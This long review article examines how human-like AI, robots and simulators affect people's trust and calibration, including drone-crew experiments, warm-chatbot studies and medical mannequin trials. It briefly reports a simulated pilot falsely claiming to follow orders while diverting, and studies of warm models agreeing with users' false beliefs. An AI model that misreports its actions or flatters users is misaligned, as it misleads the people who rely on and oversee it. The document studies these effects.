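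Humanizing language declined and objectifying language rose between the second mission and the eighth and ninth. The photographers, who had to negotiate altitude and airspeed with the pilot, also trusted it less after the second session than after the first. The navigators mostly sent it information, and their trust did not clearly change. Cohen and colleagues suggest that as the failures accumulated, people came to see the pilot less as a colleague and more as a tool, and that their trust became better calibrated.

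That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The overall tests found no significant change in either kind of language. The reported changes come from comparing individual pairs of missions. Ten missions make 45 pairs, so two kinds of language allow 90 comparisons, and we would expect four or five of them to look significant by chance. Cohen and colleagues report seven, and describe the analysis as exploratory. Crews also wrote from a "cheat sheet" of suggested messages, which left little room for either kind of language.

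Use of both kinds of language rose sharply in the last mission, when a simulated cyberattack made the pilot head for enemy territory while falsely claiming to follow orders. People seem to have used more expressive language when something strange happened, whatever they thought of the pilot's abilities. Saying "please" is also a poor guide to trust, because someone can be polite to a machine and still check everything it does.

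Falling trust alone doesn't show that trust is calibrated, either. The researchers controlled the failures, so they could have compared each person's trust with the pilot's actual failure rate, but they collected trust ratings only twice. Training that stresses a teammate's limits might produce the same drop before anything goes wrong, and that drop would also need to be compared with the teammate's actual failure rate.

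### Machines with a person behind them

The drone crews were judging a human experimenter, who played the pilot and used a restricted vocabulary to imitate a program. This hid how much the pilot could understand. If the crews believed the pilot was a program, they credited software with a person's ability to coordinate and blamed it for failures the person had staged. Some may not have believed it. In the project's earlier deception, most people who were told that a human pilot was a program later said they had suspected otherwise.

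People watching a robot demonstration can also credit the robot with skills it lacks if someone is controlling it remotely. They see real skill but attribute it to the robot rather than the operator, whereas in the case of the dropped meal, people inferred a skill they hadn't seen.

A smooth performance can make the mistake more tempting when it ought to do the reverse. Let *p* be the share of demonstrations in which the robot really acts on its own, *a* the chance that such a demonstration goes smoothly, and *h* the chance that a remotely controlled one does. Then

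$$P(\text{autonomous} \mid \text{smooth}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,h}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all robot demonstrations are autonomous, and that 30 percent of those go smoothly, compared with 90 percent of the remotely controlled ones. The chance that a smooth demonstration is autonomous is then 0.15/0.60, or one in four, so a viewer who sees one should lower their estimate from one in two. If autonomous robots became just as smooth as remotely controlled ones, a viewer could infer nothing from a smooth performance about who was in control. Smoothness is evidence of autonomy only if robots perform more smoothly alone than with a person at the controls.

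Software and a hidden person can also share control of a robot. A humanoid might walk on its own while the person speaks through it and moves its hands. Buyers who learn that the walking is autonomous may assume that the conversation is too, much as viewers in Cha and colleagues' study let small talk influence their opinion of a robot's housework. If they learn about the hidden person instead, they may dismiss the whole performance as a trick, even though the robot really can walk on its own.

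## Do people believe a human-like chatbot more when it is wrong?

A chatbot conveys both its friendliness and its answers through what it says, whereas a robot's small talk is separate from how well it carries a plate. To test whether friendliness makes people gullible, researchers therefore have to vary a chatbot's manner while keeping its answers the same, then count how many right and wrong answers people accept.

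Few experiments test whether people believe a human-like chatbot more when it is wrong. In the one that comes closest, people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one, and the difference was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Warmth seems to have made people less guarded without making them much worse at telling good answers from bad. But making a model warmer may also make its answers less accurate, and an experiment that keeps the answers the same can't detect that.

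### What people say about human-like chatbots

Many experiments only ask people to rate a chatbot. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 1,530 American adults judge answers from a simulated language model. The versions differed in whether they added speech to the text and whether they called themselves "I" or "The system".

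People rated the speaking versions as more human-like and more accurate, although adding a voice doesn't make an answer more accurate. The word "I" had no consistent effect, even though it is one of the human cues critics object to. Gen Z participants, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than older participants did and rated its answers as less accurate, but the cues affected all generations similarly.

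A human-like appearance may matter less than a voice. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly or a machine-like style. None of the eight combinations significantly changed how much people trusted its competence or its goodwill.

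Yet the people who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill. Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already trust an adviser may be more willing to describe it as human.

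Even if their explanation is right, the effect is small. On a seven-point scale of perceived human-likeness, the most human-like design scored 0.57 points higher than the most machine-like one. Going by the correlations, that difference would add only about 0.1 points to trust in the adviser's competence and 0.2 to trust in its goodwill.

As with robots, visible competence affects trust much more than a human-like manner does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and low, medium or high competence. Trust rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale from the lowest to the highest competence, and by 0.6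 from the lowest to the highest warmth. Only warmth made the chatbot seem more human.

Warmth increased trust about as much when the chatbot was incompetent as when it was capable, though 58 people are too few to rule out a difference. If this result holds, warmth raises trust in both capable and incompetent chatbots, and people can still tell them apart. But the incompetence in this experiment was noticeable, and a support agent's mistakes are often harder to spot.

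For the other half of the participants, Kadambi and colleagues varied two kinds of empathy. People trusted the chatbot more when it showed that it understood their state of mind, but not when it expressed similar feelings. This is some evidence that an agent doesn't have to say "I'm heartbroken for you" to be believed. Understanding a customer's problem is part of a support agent's job, so the extra trust may be partly deserved.

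### What people do with them

The largest study, which also measured behavior, is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). It included two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. When asked to rate the chatbot, 75 percent called it at least somewhat conscious. But fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They wrote about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

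The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, used those observations to make the chatbot more human-like in two ways. One set of changes gave it a name, a human emoji, informal language and replies that varied in speed and length. The other gave it warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. People rated the version with both sets 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but no more intelligent or competent.

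Participants then played a trust game, in which a player hands points to a partner who may return some of them or keep them all. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tested whether the groups were close enough to count as equal, a test missing from the evaluation of the Air Force's synthetic pilot. They ruled out a difference in trust larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Human-likeness did make people send more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

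This is strong evidence that a friendlier text chatbot doesn't automatically gain people's trust, but it concerns a kind of trust that matters little to a contact center. People who hand points to a chatbot are betting that it will be fair, whereas a contact center's customers need to judge whether it knows the refund policy. The chats also covered harmless topics, where the chatbot could get little wrong. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to medical or financial advice, or to chatbots that speak. Cohn and colleagues found that speech makes answers seem more accurate, which is a reason to take the warning about voices seriously.

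The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased engagement and the trust people reported. In Japan, the version with the name and informal style but without the added warmth reduced reported trust and made people less willing to use the AI again. The researchers acknowledge that these findings are tentative. Each version had only about 100 people per country, and there were 108 comparisons across six outcomes, three human-like versions and six countries, of which about five would look significant by chance. Still, a company that tests an agent's personality in one country should not assume that customers elsewhere will react the same way.

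### Accepting right and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* compares how people behaved when a chatbot was right and when it was wrong. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones from the chatbot. Participants earned a small bonus for each question they got right, and they could search the web or ask another chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

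Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). It also nearly doubled the odds of agreement with a right one, though that result just missed significance (p = .057). The two effects are almost equal, so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong. In log-odds, the effects were 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones. The difference of 0.06 has a standard error of roughly 0.5, so it could easily be chance.

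Suppose, as an invented example, that people accept 70 percent of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. The table shows how the effects from the experiment would change those rates.

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 82% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 58% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Correct decisions per 100, if the chatbot is right half the time | 65 | 62 |
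| Correct decisions per 100, if it is right 90 percent of the time | 69 | 78 |

Warmth hardly changes sensitivity, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong. It mainly lowers their cutoff for accepting an answer. At these starting rates, a lower cutoff improves people's decisions if the chatbot is right more than about 60 percent of the time and both kinds of error do equal harm. The experiment's chatbot was right only half the time, which made warmth look worse than it would with a more accurate chatbot. A contact center with an accurate agent and overly suspicious customers might reasonably want the warm version, unless accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

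In the experiment, warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. One reason is that people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer still had three options to choose from. Warmth also didn't noticeably change how often people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them disliked the warmth.

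The experiment probably understates the effect that a more human-like chatbot could have. People rated even the neutral version 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, and neither had a voice. The participants may also have been unusual, since most people who started the survey quit when they learned they would have to install tracking software.

### When a teammate's reliability varies

*Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, varied how human-like an AI was and how often it was right. Forty-four people tried to identify the locations shown in 30 Google Maps pictures, with a limit of 90 seconds per picture. Each participant led two supposed teammates, one human and one AI, whose answers Bailey had written in advance. The human was right 30 percent of the time. The AI was right 90 percent of the time for half the participants and 60 percent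 for the rest.

The AI was either a technical system that only stated its answer or "Pixie", which introduced itself enthusiastically and wrote warmly. After each picture, participants marked which teammate had influenced them more on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning the AI. They then saw the correct answer, so they could track how reliable the AI was.

| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
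|---|---|---|
| Influence of technical AI | 61.5 | 76.8 |
| Influence of Pixie | 65.2 | 68.8 |
| Participants' correct answers with technical AI | 46% | 73% |
| Participants' correct answers with Pixie | 54% | 69% |

The technical AI had 15 points more influence when it was reliable than when it was not, while the difference for Pixie was less than 4 points. The gap between these two differences was just significant (p = .042). Pixie's smaller difference resembles the trust resilience that de Visser and colleagues reported, but here each person worked with an AI of only one reliability, so nobody could have noticed it getting worse.

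People in the experiment relied on the AI too little, whereas Bailey warns that human-like cues can cause overtrust in unreliable AI. All four groups would have done better by always copying the AI, which was right 60 or 90 percent of the time. Even the unreliable AI was right twice as often as the human teammate, so Pixie's slightly greater influence at 60 percent reliability brought people closer to the right level of trust. The clearest miscalibration was at 90 percent, where Pixie influenced people less than an equally accurate technical AI did.

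Pixie's replies may also have given people more information to check. They resembled the human teammate's, which drew on clues such as architecture and road signs, while the technical AI gave only a location. Being able to check those clues against the picture might explain why participants did somewhat better with an unreliable Pixie than with an unreliable technical AI. The groups of 11 people were too small to settle this. A larger experiment could give both AIs the same clues and change only the tone.

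### How warmth can make a model less accurate

These experiments mostly ask how a human-like manner changes people's trust. The manner can also change what the model gets right. If *T* is a person's trust in a system and *c* is the system's capability on the same scale, overtrust is the gap *T* − *c*, and a new personality changes it by

$$\Delta(T - c) = \Delta T - \Delta c.$$

If making a support agent friendlier lowers its accuracy by seven percentage points but leaves customers' trust unchanged, the gap between trust and accuracy grows by seven points. A survey of customers' trust would not detect this change.

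Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a drop of about that size. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten conversations, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

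On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. It was about 12 points when the user expressed sadness.

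These errors are bad for calibration because they are hard to notice. A customer who is upset and thinks the warranty covers a cracked screen is unlikely to question an agent that kindly agrees. Standard tests could also miss the problem, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of them.

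Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth had caused the errors by fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing the models to be warm, with no further training, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

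Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They argue that the proper comparison is with a model trained on the original replies. They collected almost ten times as many conversations from the same source and trained three models on them. Models trained on the original replies became about as unreliable as those trained on warm ones, and sometimes more so. One model's score on common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 percent whether it was trained on the original or the warm replies. They attribute the decline to a mismatch between the rambling chats used for training and the short factual questions used for testing.

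Both groups could be partly right. At least two of Shi and colleagues' three models were small, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm and cold training only in larger models, and their one model that lost general ability also had about 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning itself may therefore cause most of the damage in small models, while warmth causes more of it in large ones. If training a model to be direct makes it more accurate, the cold training may also have hidden some of the damage from fine-tuning.

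Shi and colleagues' own follow-up suggests that warmth does some harm. They trained the same models on examples that matched the tests. One version used a warm tone everywhere, and another used it only for emotional support, with a direct, firm or professional tone for other tasks. The warm version stayed within two points of the original on a test of common misconceptions, but it did worse on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true.

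| Honesty score | Original model | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models scored lower on the honesty test when they were warm in every situation than when their tone suited the task. However, the test has only 125 questions, and this experiment didn't include a version with an unchanged tone. A company that wants a friendly support agent would do better to make it kind to a distressed caller and plain about the refund policy.

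Ibrahim and colleagues' models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven also became more likely to withhold agreement or reassurance that the user deserved. So an agent that avoids flattery is not necessarily a better guide to what is true. For example, if a customer is right about a refund and the agent won't confirm it, the customer may give up a valid claim.

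### Why a human yardstick misleads

A human-like chatbot encourages people to judge it as they would a person. Judging people's abilities this way works fairly well, because someone who can do a hard task can usually do an easier one of the same kind. A clerk who can explain how a pension is taxed can almost certainly add up a bill. Language models don't follow the same order of difficulty. A model may beat most people at one task and fail at another that people find easy.

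*The Decision to Verify* included a question about which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot told some participants it was the malaria mosquito. The chatbot could search the web and summarize the results in seconds, yet it made a mistake that even a child might notice, since a species of mosquito isn't a single animal.

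Judging a chatbot as if it were a person can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Someone who sees it summarize a long contract will expect it to read a simple question carefully. But if they see the mosquito answer first, they may decide that the chatbot is stupid and ignore a good summary of the contract. A supervisor could similarly take an agent off all complex cases because it confused two product names, even if it handled those cases better than the human clerks did.

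People in the experiment did not seem to be good judges of which questions were hard for the chatbot. When they rated a question as difficult for it, they were much less likely to have agreed with its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They were also slightly less accurate overall on those questions. But they gave the ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard for the chatbot because they had already rejected its answer.

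A chatbot's weaknesses can also change quickly. The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but newer chatbots got most of them right, so the researchers had to write harder questions. A supervisor who learned last year which questions an agent gets wrong could trust it too little today.

Changing a model's tone can also change its strengths in ways that nobody could predict from how friendly its replies sound. Shi and colleagues instructed Llama, one of the small models, to be warm in all its replies. Its score in mathematics rose from 39 to 65 percent, possibly because the detailed instruction helped it reason, but its score in medical reasoning fell from 43 to 22 percent. The same instruction lowered another model's score on general knowledge from 73 to 62 percent.

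People plausibly judge a chatbot more by human standards when it seems human-like, but these experiments don't test this. A direct test would show people either a plain or a human-like chatbot succeeding at one task, then ask them to predict how it would do at several others. If human-likeness has this effect, people who saw the human-like version would make worse predictions on tasks where the model's abilities differ from a person's.

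### Angry customers and silent errors

In customer service, inflated expectations can turn into anger at the company. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analyzed records from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments. When customers began the conversation angry, a human-like chatbot left them less satisfied than a plainer one, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less willing to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way.

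Crolic and colleagues attribute the effect to expectations. People expected more from the human-like chatbot before it had done anything, so they were more disappointed when it fell short. This is good evidence that human-likeness can make a chatbot seem more capable than it is, at least at first, but it doesn't show whether customers believed wrong answers.

The finding seems to conflict with earlier evidence that customers are more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it is human-like. Both can be true if calm customers excuse a human-like chatbot and angry customers resent it. Complaints would then be a poor measure of a chatbot's accuracy, because their number would depend on customers' mood as well as the chatbot's mistakes.

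Complaint counts also miss errors that customers don't notice. In an invented example, a plain agent gives a wrong answer in 5 percent of calls, and customers notice and report 40 percent of those errors. A warm agent gives a wrong answer in 12 percent of calls, and its customers notice and report 15 percent of them. The plain agent gets 20 complaints per 1,000 calls and the warm one gets 18, so a supervisor who counted complaints would choose the warm agent even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

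Checking a random sample of calls against the company's policies would reveal the difference. In 200 calls, the supervisor would expect to find about 10 errors by the plain agent and 24 by the warm one. The supervisor should also sort the sample by task and include calls in which the customer is upset or mistaken, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models do worst in those situations.

None of these experiments included contact-center supervisors, so the results may not apply to them. A supervisor sees far more calls than any customer, can look up the right answer and is seldom the one the agent is trying to comfort. Reani and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about investing were less influenced by how human the adviser seemed, which suggests that knowing the subject offers some protection. But a supervisor who listens to a few recordings hears the same warm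 voice as the customer, and may not look up the policy if the customer sounds satisfied and the agent sounds sure.

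## Does realistic practice build skill or only confidence?

A supervisor won over by a machine's pleasant voice misjudges the machine, but a trainee who practices with a lifelike machine can also misjudge their own skill and carry that mistake into treating a real patient.

Trials with medical mannequins suggest that realism sometimes improves skill by the end of a course, mainly in hands-on tasks, but seldom show a lasting advantage. Learners tend to prefer realistic equipment whether or not it helps them. The evidence that realism makes them overconfident is weaker than the best-known trial suggests. With AI patients, feedback on the trainee's performance may matter more than how real the patient seems.

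### A lifelike mannequin and a simple one

For *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence* (2019), Massoth, Röder and colleagues taught resuscitation to 135 fourth-year medical students in Münster, Germany. Sixty-seven trained in a mock intensive care unit on SimMan 3G, a mannequin that breathes, speaks, turns blue and has pupils that react. The other 68 trained in an ordinary ward room on a simpler mannequin. Both groups had the same lessons.

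The students answered 20 questions about resuscitation before and after the course and rated themselves. They then treated a simulated cardiac arrest in teams of four, and two raters scored videos of the teams.

| | Realistic mannequin | Simple mannequin |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before the course (of 20) | 12 | 11.5 |
| Knowledge after the course (of 20) | 16.5 | 16 |
| Checked the heart rhythm | 51% | 69% |
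| Kept up chest compressions while preparing the defibrillator | 21% | 42% |
| Never checked breathing | 20% | 5% |
| Favored realistic simulation before the course | 84% | 69% |
| Favored realistic simulation after the course | 88% | 38% |

Knowledge scores rose by 4.5 points in both groups. Judging by the spread of the final scores, the realistic mannequin is unlikely to have added more than about one and a half correct answers.

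The simple mannequin's advantage in practical skill is less certain. Students who trained on it did significantly better on four measures, including the three in the table, but the researchers compared the groups on about 25 measures, and about one would look significant by chance.

After the course, 41 percent of the students who had trained on the realistic mannequin thought they were better at handling a resuscitation than the other group, whom they had never seen perform. Massoth and colleagues conclude that realistic simulation inflated the students' confidence.

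### How much of this was overconfidence

The 41 percent had little basis for thinking they were better than the other group, but many of them could have been right. If two groups are equally skilled, half of each group performs better than the typical member of the other. To show that the group overrated itself, the researchers would also need to report how many members thought they were worse. They don't give the matching figure for students with the simple mannequin, so we can't tell from the 41 percent whether realism made the difference.

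A better test would ask students to predict their marks. If *p* is the average mark that a group predicts and *m* the average mark it earns, the overconfidence due to the realistic mannequin is

$$(p_{\text{realistic}} - m_{\text{realistic}}) - (p_{\text{simple}} - m_{\text{simple}}).$$

The trial's main aim was to compare how students in each group rated their own knowledge, skill and confidence on six numerical scales. The published results give percentages from the questions about the other group and the equipment, but not the average self-ratings.

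Several of those questions measured students' faith in the equipment. Before the course, 69 percent of the students with the realistic mannequin thought it would give them an advantage in learning. Afterward, only 53 percent did. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but we would expect a rise if practicing on the mannequin had given students this belief. They seem to have formed it when they learned which mannequin they would get.

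The trial is more convincing about why people keep believing in realistic simulation. Students who used the simple mannequin found that it taught them well, and the share of them who favored realistic simulation fell from 69 to 38 percent. Students who used the realistic one also learned a lot but never tried the simple one, so they had no reason to reconsider. This resembles the naive realism of people who kept choosing lifelike displays that didn't help them. A medical school that surveys only the students who used its expensive mannequin will probably find that they consider it worth buying.

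The design also makes the results less certain than they appear. The medical faculty divided the students into groups of about ten, and the researchers assigned whole groups to a mannequin. Students in a group share a tutor and hear one another's opinions, so ten of them provide less information than ten unconnected people. The usual correction divides the number of people by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

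where *m* is the group size and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. If ρ were only 0.05, the 135 students would count as about 94. The difference in their initial faith in realistic simulation, 84 percent against 69, would no longer be significant. The gap after the course, 88 against 38 percent, is large enough to survive.

Tutors and video raters also knew which mannequin each student had used. The researchers expected the realistic group to overrate itself, so a rater who shared that expectation might have marked those students more harshly.

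Other trials give mixed evidence on confidence. Massoth and colleagues describe one of their earlier trials, in which students learned equally well from simulation and from discussing cases but rated themselves higher after simulation. That suggests hands-on practice can inflate confidence, whatever the mannequin looks like. *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled five trials and found almost no difference in confidence between people who trained with realistic simulation and those who trained with simpler simulation or none (0.03 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.21 to 0.28). The review has errors, such as listing the Münster trial as a gain in knowledge for realism when both groups gained equally, so this average is only a rough guide.

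One trial in that review did find the pattern that Massoth and colleagues warn about. In a 2015 study by Curran, students who practiced newborn resuscitation on a realistic mannequin were more confident than the others but no more skilled. But extra confidence can be justified. In a 2021 trial by Tufts, students with the realistic mannequin did better on 4 of 11 tasks and felt more confident in 3 of 14 areas.

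### When realism helped

*Manikin physical realism for resuscitation education* (Donoghue, Allan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies for the international body that evaluates research on resuscitation. It pooled eight randomized trials, with 550 people, that tested skill in a simulated emergency at the end of a course. People who trained on more realistic mannequins scored 0.66 standard deviations higher, which means the average person in that group would outperform about three-quarters of the other group.

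The results behind that average vary widely. Six of the eight trials found no significant difference, and the confidence interval runs from 0.08, a negligible effect, to 1.25, a very large one. The average also excludes the Münster trial, where the differences in skill favored the simple mannequin. Donoghue and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. They found no significant effect on knowledge.

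Realism is most likely to help when the trainee has to feel or do something that a simple model copies badly. In a 2018 trial by McCoy that the review covers, students trained on a realistic mannequin pressed the chest to an average depth of 4.6 centimeters, closer to the guideline minimum of 5 than the other students' 3.9. They also called for emergency help after 25 seconds, compared with 80 for the others, but their compressions were slightly too fast, at 123 a minute.

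In a similar example from surgery, Lefor, Harada and colleagues reviewed 17 randomized studies in *The effect of simulator fidelity on procedure skill training* and found that simple simulators did about as well as realistic ones in 15. In one of the two exceptions, surgeons in training practiced joining blood vessels, and those who used the more realistic model scored higher overall when they operated on a live animal. The other exception was a study of inserting a tube into a vein.

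A simple simulator can cost far less than a realistic one. In one study that Lefor and colleagues describe, a free cardboard box taught keyhole surgery skills as well as a €30,000 system. But a finding that two simulators teach equally well often means only that a small study found no significant difference. Studies also label simulators inconsistently. For example, one kind of video trainer counted as simple in one study and realistic in another.

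Two trials tested whether a simple simulator was good enough. Gu, Witter and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of simulator fidelity on acquiring non-technical skills*, trained 36 doctors to lead a team, communicate and make decisions in an emergency. The simple simulator was a plastic head and torso, with pillows and blankets for the lower body. Its voice came from a loudspeaker in the room, and a helper described physical signs when the doctor asked about them. The realistic simulator was a SimMan 3G mannequin. After each exercise, an instructor discussed the team's performance for 20 minutes.

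All 36 doctors then took the same test on the realistic mannequin. On a seven-point scale, those who had trained on the simple version averaged 4.0 and the others 3.8. Gu and colleagues decided beforehand that a loss of more than one point from training on the simple version would matter, and the confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 0.4. For comparison, they cite an earlier study in which third-year trainees scored 1.5 points higher than first-year trainees.

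The realistic group even had the advantage of being tested on a familiar mannequin. But the simple version kept what the task needed, with the same monitor, drugs and teammates, and the doctors could ask whether the patient had a pulse. It might have been much worse at teaching them to find the pulse themselves.

Offenbacher, Petti and colleagues used teddy bears as patients in *Learning Outcomes of High-fidelity versus Table-Top Simulation in Undergraduate Emergency Medicine Education*. Each of 55 students learned two topics with a bear and two with a SimMan 3G mannequin. They averaged 7.3 out of 10 on the bear topics and 7.0 on the others. The difference was within the one-point margin the researchers had set for calling the methods equivalent. The test was multiple choice, so the results are good evidence of learning facts but weak evidence of practical skill.

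### What carried over to patients

Some of the few tests on real patients involve fiber-optic intubation, in which a doctor uses a thin camera scope to guide a breathing tube into the windpipe. *Achieving Competency in Fiber-Optic Intubation Among Resident Physicians* (Melvin, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) compared a realistic virtual-reality trainer with a wooden block. According to Lacy's summary, *Does Fidelity of Simulation Equipment Matter in Fiber-Optic Airway Training?* (2023), 24 doctors each practiced 20 times. Those who used the virtual-reality trainer needed an average of 899 seconds of training, compared with 1,358 for the others, and became competent sooner.

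Four months later, the two groups did not differ significantly when they performed the procedure on patients, though a trial of only 24 doctors could have missed a real difference. Realism had clearly saved less than eight minutes of practice per doctor, which may or may not justify the price of the trainer.

Practicing on a simple model can improve how trainees perform on real patients. In *Fiberoptic Orotracheal Intubation on Anesthetized Patients*, some trainees practiced on a simple model while others only had lessons. Two anesthesiologists who didn't know which trainees had used the model then watched them intubate patients. Those who had used it were faster, succeeded more often and got better ratings. They learned to steer the scope even though the model didn't closely resemble a patient.

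Few studies test trainees on real patients. Only one of the 17 studies that Lefor and colleagues reviewed did so, and two others used live animals. None of the 21 studies in Donoghue and colleagues' review measured care of real patients. Even in simulations, the benefit of realism can fade. In a 2011 trial by Lo, students who trained on the realistic mannequin scored 83 percent at the end of the course and the others scored 70 percent, but a year later the difference was gone. *Effect of training using high-versus low-fidelity simulator mannequins on neonatal intubation skills* found no difference between the two types of mannequin among 28 children's doctors, either immediately after training or six to nine months later.

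Besides whether practice helps, an instructor needs to know whether a good score on a simulator predicts good work on a patient. *Validation status of definitive airway management simulators*, a systematic review, found that researchers had assessed this for four of the five simulators used for fiber-optic practice. The evidence was weaker for simulators of ordinary intubation. A high score on a simulator that nobody has checked this way is a poor reason to let a trainee work unsupervised.

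The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), its guidelines on teaching resuscitation, gives realistic mannequins only a weak recommendation, for places that already have the staff and equipment to run them. It advises instructors to choose mannequin features that suit the lesson, such as a compressible chest for practicing compressions. But it strongly recommends devices that give trainees feedback on their chest compressions. Seventeen randomized trials with health professionals support these devices, showing moderate to large improvements. Instructors are unreliable at judging compressions by eye, so without a device, they and their students may not know what to correct.

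### Trusting an AI patient and trusting its feedback

The software that plays an AI standardized patient often also marks the student. The student may be right to trust its portrayal of the patient but not its marking, or the reverse.

*MedEasy* describes a system that uses separate components to play a patient and evaluate the student. One classifies each question the student asks, and another writes the patient's reply from the case notes. After the consultation, a third compares the record with a list of criteria. The paper argues that trust in the encounter and trust in the evaluation may develop differently, and that a plausible patient doesn't guarantee complete or appropriate feedback. It bases this argument on earlier research and didn't measure it, but the 12 medical students who tried the system questioned its criteria and noticed that it lacked some actions they wanted to take.

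Suppose a student asks whether the pain "goes anywhere", and the first component misreads this as a question about travel. The patient gives a vague answer, and the student later gets feedback that they forgot to ask whether the pain spreads. If the patient was convincing, the student may believe the feedback and doubt a skill they have. Another student might word the question badly and wrongly blame the software. *MedEasy* notes that learners may have to decide whether a problem comes from the case, the software or their own reasoning. Showing how the program interpreted each question would help them decide.

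The 12 students in *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, an earlier study from the same project, had all worked with human actors. One complained that actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague", and students said this could turn a consultation into a game. They wanted an AI patient that fitted what they were practicing and had clear rules for when information would appear. Yellow skin, for example, should be visible immediately, while other facts should emerge only when a student asked the right question. They also wanted clear information about the program's purpose, limits and marking rules. An AI patient that met these requests would be easier to interpret, but the study did not measure whether it would teach students more.

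### Novice counselors and simulated clients

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in skill among 94 people with less than a year of counseling experience. In a 75-minute session, each person had a ten-minute text chat with one AI patient, practiced for 20 minutes with a second, and had another ten-minute chat with a third. During practice, half got feedback from a separate AI model, which identified what was good or bad about their messages and suggested better ones.

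Experienced counselors had written the patients' instructions, which included resisting advice. At least 88 of the 94 participants rated each patient as authentic, with average ratings above 6 out of 7.

The researchers measured skill with AI classifiers that estimated how many of each person's messages used a technique well or badly. Participants also rated their confidence in their abilities from 0 to 7. The table shows how each measure changed between the first chat and the last.

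| Change | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill (percentage points)** | | |
| Messages showing strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Messages reflecting the patient's words well | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Messages asking good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Messages making poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |
| **Confidence (points on the scale)** | | |
| Exploring the patient's concerns | +0.36 | +0.13 |
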